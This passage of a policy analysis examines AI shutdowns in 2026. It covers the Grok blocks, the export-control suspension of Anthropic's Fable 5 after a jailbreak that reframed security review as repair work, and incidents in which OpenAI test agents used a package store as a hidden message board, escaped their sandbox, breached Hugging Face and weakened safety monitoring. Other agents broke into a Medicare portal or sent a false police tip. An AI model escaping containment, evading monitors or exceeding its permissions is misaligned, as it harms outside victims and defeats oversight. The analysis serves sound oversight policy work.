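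The blocks probably added to the pressure on xAI, which also faced investigations by Britain's communications regulator, opened on 12 January, and by California's attorney general, opened two days later. The changes were incomplete. Reuters journalists who tested the Grok chatbot in late January still obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

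The best-known estimate of the harm came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's account had posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The sample did not include images people had made privately, and the group could not establish from it how many different people appeared or which of them had consented. The three governments did not give such a count when they announced Grok's return. Only X and xAI had the account details and prompts needed to produce a fuller count, and blocking access did not oblige them to hand these over.

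### The case for acting before full proof

Malaysia's regulator described its block as a preventive and proportionate measure while legal processes continued. The argument for a preventive block is strongest when harm is growing quickly and victims can't undo it, as when other people have already copied a sexualised picture of a child. Waiting for a complete count would have allowed more such pictures, and losing access to a chatbot for a few weeks is minor by comparison.

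The Italian case also supports quick action. The Garante took 19 months to get from its urgent order to a final decision, which a court then annulled. If it had demanded nothing until its investigation ended, it might have obtained nothing. By suspending ChatGPT first, it got new privacy notices, a way to object and a basic age check within a month. A regulator also has to get most of its evidence from the provider, which has less reason to hurry if its service stays online during the inquiry.

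But a regulator also needs a reason to act immediately. The breach that prompted the Italian order was over, and the Garante could have set a deadline for the other changes before limiting the service. Grok was a more immediate danger, though a narrower stop would have been better there too. xAI could have disabled image editing and left the rest of the chatbot running. The governments, acting from outside the company, blocked all of Grok.

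Regulators can also order a provider to preserve evidence. On 8 January 2026, two days before Indonesia's block, the European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order did not stop Grok from producing images, but it legally barred X from deleting its records while officials decided what to request.

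## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI model away from the public, and the controls stayed in place for 18 days. Officials acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of how dangerous that was.

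### From release to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which use it for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was released to the public with safety classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

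Relations were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a judge found the label unlawful, but Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case.

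*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's findings may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

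Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its models. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Digital Today, citing Politico, says the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient.

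According to Anthropic, officials told the company at 1 pm on Friday that it had 90 minutes to take both models down. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of over 100 US companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

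### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text that Bloomberg obtained and News Times reproduced in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as any organisation incorporated abroad. Giving such a person controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to their home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

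OpenAI had complied in Italy by blocking connections from Italy. Anthropic could not comply by blocking locations, because the ban applied to a French engineer working in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the order took effect at once, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

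Even Mythos 5's short list of vetted users did not keep the model available, because American companies employ foreigners too. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted the listed organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. If his first letter had included these exemptions, the listed organisations might never have lost the model.

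The worldwide effect was hardly an accident, though. Hours before the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw both models altogether.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser who had previously run its AI policy, gave the administration's side on X that weekend. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), he said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had imposed the export control reluctantly, and he denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. He also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved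 to fix the problem or pause access.

Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, but it could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

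In its first statement, on the night of the order, Anthropic said it had seen only a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. After two weeks of tests, it gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which names several weaker models that found the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also acknowledges, as the first statement did not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

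There is little independent evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, read the research paper and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this everyday defensive work that should never have led to an export control. She is well qualified to judge, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, and she has long campaigned against export controls on security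 tools.

About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes their view that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The signers knew the competing models from daily use, but according to Moussouris they had not read Amazon's paper.

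Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He did not describe its findings. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

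The comparison with weaker models answers only part of the government's worry. It shows that this use of the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, but not what would have happened if someone had tried the same approach on harder targets, where Mythos is better than other models. Testing on known and planted flaws is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard fails, but a poor way to find the limits of the model's abilities once it has failed. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute developed within hours and extended to longer agent tasks within days. Skilled testers could evidently get past the safeguards, though the public evidence suggests that Amazon's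 method did not lead to anything dangerous.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private "is informed" letter. These letters take effect without public consultation, and the bureau has used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), they normally concern particular buyers, but the one sent to Anthropic applied to every foreign person.

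Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a rule on exports for military intelligence use in a fixed set of countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Britain and Canada. The other is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

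All of this assumes that letting someone use a model is an export. When a user in France sends Fable 5 a prompt, the weights stay on the server and only the answer goes to France. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the department could claim to control. The weights are plainly technology, but a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the fault. Some answers might count as technology too, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as attack software. A ban on all foreign use goes much further, since most answers have nothing to do with attacks. To justify it, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

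Some evidence suggests that existing law does not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology over the internet. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the controls already applied. The deemed-export rule also requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The bureau treats cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

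The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to Fable 5 could obtain some of the technology through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from an ordinary finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis is novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein was somewhat more favorable, calling that basis plausible on its face.

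No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers this Legion's most consequential argument, because the Supreme Court used the doctrine in February to strike down the administration's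 emergency tariffs.

No ruling in Legion's case had been reported by early December 2026. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the company filed, which left little for a judge to block. Legion could still argue that it faces a threat, since Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

### What changed before the return

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

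Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists these three promises, which Lutnick recorded in his letter of 30 June. In its announcement, Anthropic offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for joint research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. It also set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

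The letter allows the department to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are not public.

Nothing Anthropic announced addressed nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what, if anything, the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Foreign users got their access back, so if their access was itself the danger on 12 June, that danger remained on 1 July. The actual concern was probably the jailbreak, with the restriction on foreigners serving as the available legal tool.

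### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria and uses the total to assign a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists, but not lower it.

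CNAS proposed its own four criteria on 26 June, while the models were still restricted. The two lists overlap a good deal:

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What can an attacker do that was impossible before? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily could others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
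| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No equivalent |
| Does it last through long conversations and agent tasks? | No equivalent | Depth |

The larger difference is who scores the jailbreaks. Anthropic and its partners designed their scale for developers to use and share with governments. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and choose a proportionate response, from a patch to a full withdrawal.

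In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer scores zero for capability gain and is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today would be rated level 0 because every scanner already detects it. As Anthropic describes them, Amazon's findings would presumably also be rated level 0.

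So the draft incorporates the argument that Anthropic had just been making to the government. The argument is reasonable because blocking one model achieves little when others can do the same thing. But it also makes the standard looser as models improve across the industry. Once several companies sell models that can find a given kind of dangerous flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability in any one of them scores zero, even though attackers as a group are better off than before.

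### What the suspension cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but there is no public estimate of what they lost. Its other models stayed online, so most people could switch to a slightly weaker one. Legion told the court that the shutdown did its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, although the model had been on sale for only three days. According to Spencer Fane's lawyers, contracts offered customers little protection because an 18-day suspension is too long for the usual credits for short outages and may be too short to justify ending the contract.

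The signers of the open letter worried most about defenders, the people who find and repair flaws before attackers use them. Their two main points partly conflict, because if Fable 5 was no better than its rivals at this work, defenders could use the rivals too. The concern about defenders is more convincing for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Withdrawing it deprived defenders of a tool without hindering attackers, unless an attacker had gained access through one of those organisations. The partial return on 26 June helped only American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when Fable 5 came back.

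Some politicians in allied countries saw the suspension as a warning about relying on foreign technology. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". A week before the order, the White House had told its security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces rely on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* remarks that the government then made Anthropic cut off America's allies in the same way.

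Some of the harm outlasted the suspension. The new classifier raises more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that this is the daily work of defence. She also expects other American companies to make their filters oversensitive for fear of a similar order. Neither she nor Anthropic gives a figure for the extra false alarms. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a column for lawyers, reports that Fable 5 was more restrictive after its return, but its example was patent questions about pharmaceuticals, and the new cybersecurity classifier may not have been the cause.

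### Whether the fix needed a shutdown

From the night of 12 June, the suspension prevented members of the public from using Fable 5 for an attack, whether by Amazon's method or any other. It came quickly, about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent and nine hours after the first call to Anthropic.

How much harm the suspension prevented depends mostly on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's remaining models also did the tasks in Amazon's report, so for those tasks d in the earlier formula (the share of harm that moves to another service) would be close to 1 and the benefit close to zero. If the bypass could have unlocked attacks that only a Mythos-class model can carry out, d would be much lower and the benefit of each day offline would be large. No public evidence shows that the bypass could do this, or that anyone used it in a real attack.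 Anthropic keeps customers' data from these models for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched for other uses of the technique. Its account of the models' return does not include the result of any such search.

Anthropic did not need the shutdown to find the cause, because Amazon's researchers had described it before the order went out. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had to search for their fault while it was losing them money. Training a classifier to block the Fable 5 fault required the researchers' report, a copy of the model and some engineers, so Anthropic could have done it with Fable 5 still online. Fable 5 already passed some sensitive requests to weaker models, so Anthropic could also have sent all security-related coding to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. This narrower restriction would have inconvenienced programmers for two weeks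 but left everyone else's work unaffected.

Officials can fairly reply that Anthropic did not offer to change the classifier. The company thought the behaviour was harmless and might well have left the classifier as it was. Pressure probably brought about the fix, or at least sped it up, much as the Garante's order did with OpenAI's privacy notices. Officials also had to decide within about a day, without two weeks of comparative tests. Because a suspension can be reversed and a successful attack on a bank or a power grid cannot, it was reasonable to take the report seriously before anyone had determined how serious it was.

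That is a better reason for haste than for this particular demand. Nobody can train and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so the only way to meet the deadline was to withdraw the models. Threatening to suspend them within a few days, and switching off the riskiest uses in the meantime, would have kept up the pressure with much less disruption. Moussouris would say that even this was too much, because she thinks the fix does more harm than the flaw.

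### Rasser's case for graduated remedies

Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argues that the government lacked any option between doing nothing and shutting the models down. He wants Congress to create an independent agency to review the security of advanced models, and to give the government a specific emergency power to act on its findings. The remedy would depend on the risk:

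- for a narrow jailbreak, a patch and monitoring
- for a moderate increase in what misusers can do, conditions on release, narrower access and more logging
- for a dangerous capability behind safeguards that people can bypass, temporary restrictions and a required fix
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order with a classified review

After receiving a credible and urgent report, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then order a temporary remedy. An independent evaluator would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The government would carry the burden of proof, and companies could go to court.

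Rasser answers several objections. One is that industry would capture such an agency, or politicians would control it. He replies that what happened in June was worse, since a private report from one company reached a cabinet secretary by telephone and nobody outside the government checked it. He would also give the agency's leaders fixed terms and fund it from taxes rather than industry fees. Another objection is that three days is too short, given that developers test their own models for months. He replies that the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from testing the model before release. That depends on a mandatory 30-day review before every major release, which companies may see as a form of licensing. It also depends on funding, and CAISI, which he would build on, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

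Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, and that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not cooperate.

The proposal also has two gaps. If a bypass let someone attack a hospital tonight, officials could not wait 72 hours for a review. They would have to classify it as an acute threat and act first, on much the same evidence they had in June. Sacks was already describing Amazon's finding as a cyber weapon, and might have classified it as an acute threat. The written explanation would not be due for 30 days, so the government could have kept both models offline for all 18 days of the suspension without providing one.

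## AI agents that reached outside systems without permission in 2026

In a run of incidents that came to light between July and October 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were running for their own tests and research got into other organisations' computers, or did things on public websites that nobody had asked them to do. No user was behind these incidents, whereas US officials had restricted Fable 5 because they feared what its users might do with it. Taking a public model offline would not have stopped the agents, because they weren't running on the public service. Only the companies' staff could have switched them off, and for most of the time staff didn't know there was a reason to.

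### The pause before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The others, which did most of the hacking, ran on a research model that the company never planned to release. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without its usual safety classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It relied instead on a sealed test environment with no direct internet access.

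OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, then found a way through the store to the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board. The staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

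A week later the agents overloaded the store and it crashed. OpenAI's technical report says staff took the store offline on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. Staff cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found a different flaw, reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

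OpenAI halted the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but ended the halt four days too early. Staff had repaired the fault they had found, but the leaders of the response did not know that agents in separate runs were sharing discoveries, although the team in May and the on-call staff in June had seen this. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach if staff had restarted it with the same gap in their knowledge.

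### Who noticed, and who could stop it

From 11 July, agents used login credentials left exposed online to get into Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the company's server processes and copied four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test, but OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's reconstruction, instead dates the attack to 9 to 13 July and reports that most of its 17,600 actions failed.

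Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, early in the week of 13 July, when it was flagged by the company's alert system, which uses a language model to pick out real threats. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. Without knowing this, it could lock the agents out but could not ask OpenAI to stop them. From 13 to 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's own research systems instead.

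Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out in hours what would normally have taken days. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. A company that relies on a hosted model for its defence could also find itself unable to use the model to analyse an attack if someone suspended it during that attack.

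On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 pm UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 5:37 pm. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have made the connection so quickly without its records. OpenAI informed Hugging Face that day and made the incident public on 21 July.

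The halt on 19 July came six days after the harm to Hugging Face had ended, so it prevented none of it. It interrupted the attack on OpenAI's own systems but left behind 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, which staff had to find and remove separately. Staff also had to find every copy of the research model. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more little-used version. The full shutdown took ten days even though OpenAI controlled the servers and every known copy, which are about the easiest conditions a kill switch could have.

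OpenAI learned about the cause mostly by rereading stored records of the models' actions and reasoning. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Earlier training had also rewarded some agents for cheating by probing the systems around them. OpenAI wants future agents to stop and report an impossible task. In late August, ExploitGym was still off, and the company was gradually resuming other research work under closer monitoring and tighter network limits.

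Two House members cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, although the bill excludes structured testing.

### The Medicare portal

While searching old records, OpenAI also found a break-in that nobody had noticed. In June, staff had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time.

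The agent took public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later described the direct effects as minor. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the agent also reached three other systems.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff opened the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called it "unacceptable" (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI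 Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI apologised later that month.

A shutdown could have helped only during the break-in, in the early hours of 19 June, when nobody was watching. By August there was nothing left to stop, but the portal still had the flaw, and anyone else who found it could have used it. For the last four weeks before the email, OpenAI's security team knew about the flaw and the portal's owner did not. A telephone call would have told the owner about it, which switching off every OpenAI model in August would not have done.

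### Australia's response

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans a new AI safety regulator and a law to set mandatory standards, which it hopes to introduce in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that break the security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Companies would also have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developers' intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

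Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the government is considering, and none of them is a power to shut a model down. That fits the Medicare case, where the avoidable delay was in telling the agency. Fortune (2026) notes that no US law requires such disclosures, while EU law gives the largest providers 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought OpenAI's email forward by two weeks, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI knew.

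The review recommends that the government consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and that it protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses. These recommendations may conflict. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it searched its own records, and a company that expects prosecution has less reason to search. Unless the protection is generous, the offence could make the next such break-in harder to discover. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, would answer that AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The government has not published the review, so it isn't clear how the reviewers weighed the two recommendations.

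### Anthropic cuts its agents off from the internet

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken actions on real websites that staff had not intended. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam but went undetected for about two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, so a kill switch reserved for the most capable models would not have covered this case.

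Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension acted as a circuit breaker, though Anthropic apparently decided on it at the time rather than setting a threshold beforehand. The models could keep running and lost only their ability to reach other people's websites.

Running tests without internet access doesn't require anyone to recognise a bad action while it is happening. If detection takes two months, a shutdown that waits for it will nearly always come too late, but an agent without internet access can't send the tip at all. Anthropic's tests lose some realism, because agents behave differently without live websites. The precaution also depends on how well the test environment is sealed. OpenAI had meant to keep its ExploitGym agents off the internet too, but they reached it anyway.

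### Where the time went

The table gives the main dates in 2026, mostly from the companies' own accounts.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 11–13 July | 19 June | July |
| Detection by the provider | 19 July | By 12 August | Around September |
| Halt | 19 July | None, as the break-in was long over | By 9 October, for live internet access |
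| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | Around September |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September, by the Australian government | 9 October |
| Longest delay | Action to detection, 8 days | Action to detection, up to 54 days | Action to detection, about two months |

In all three cases, the provider took longer to notice what its agent had done than to complete any other step. In the earlier formula for harm prevented, D (the day of detection) came after T (the day the harm would have ended anyway), so a faster switch would not have helped the outside victims. OpenAI sent its email 29 days after it discovered the Medicare break-in, which was the longest delay that someone could have ended simply by deciding to.

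How quickly an intrusion was discovered also depended on the victim. Hugging Face itself found the intruder within days and ended the attack before OpenAI knew about it, but Services Australia learned of its intruder from an email almost three months later.

The Hugging Face figure makes OpenAI's response look faster than a count from the alert of 27 June would. That alert came 14 days before the breach and 22 days before the final halt. Counted this way, the longest delay was between noticing something odd and understanding it. A faster switch would not have shortened that delay, but a rule requiring staff to stop first and investigate afterwards might have.

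### What an automatic cut-off could have done

OpenAI's 30-minute rule now makes a pause the default after a severe alert. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, took control of a server and created another administrator account. A pause after 30 minutes would have come before all of this, if the alert had counted as severe.

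OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not been running these monitors on the ExploitGym evaluations. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI tuned the monitors in hindsight to catch this type of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. Fortune (2026) nevertheless regards real-time or near-real-time monitoring as critical to preventing another such breach, and it's hard to see what else could trigger a stop in time.

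Automatic stops are also much less disruptive inside a company than on a public service. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, every user lost access to it. If a false alarm ends an internal test, researchers lose some computing time and have to run the test again. A company can therefore set a low threshold for stopping internal tests, which would be hard to do for a model that hospitals use.

The threshold for a shutdown is easier to set in a sealed test, where any sign that an agent has reached the internet is reason enough to stop it, without anyone having to judge its intentions. The Medicare agent had been asked to do research online, so visiting a government statistics site was part of its job. A monitor would have had to distinguish the break-in from the ordinary visits just before it within the hour. Even an instant halt would have come too late for the false police tip, because the entire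 incident consisted of sending one form. A rule that a person must approve anything an agent submits to an outside website could have prevented it, but would also slow down a great deal of harmless work.

All of these cut-offs depend on monitoring that keeps working while agents misbehave. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. If an agent can switch off or blind the monitor, no alarm sounds, no automatic halt triggers, and staff may assume that all is well. The risk was already visible on July 19, when the secrets that agents read included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert that day. OpenAI is building a system that ends a test if nobody answers a page, but someone or something still has to send the page. It would be safer to run the monitor and the switch on systems that the agents cannot reach, and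 to treat a loss of monitoring as a reason to stop.

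## Banned accounts: what cutting off a customer leaves undone

The most common way to shut off an AI service is to close one customer's account. The customer can open another account or switch to a competitor, so a ban's effect depends largely on what else the provider does. Providers' other actions varied widely in three recent cases: a spying operation in 2025, a pair of propaganda campaigns in 2026, and a school shooting in Canada whose perpetrator had been banned from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

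### An espionage campaign that used Claude

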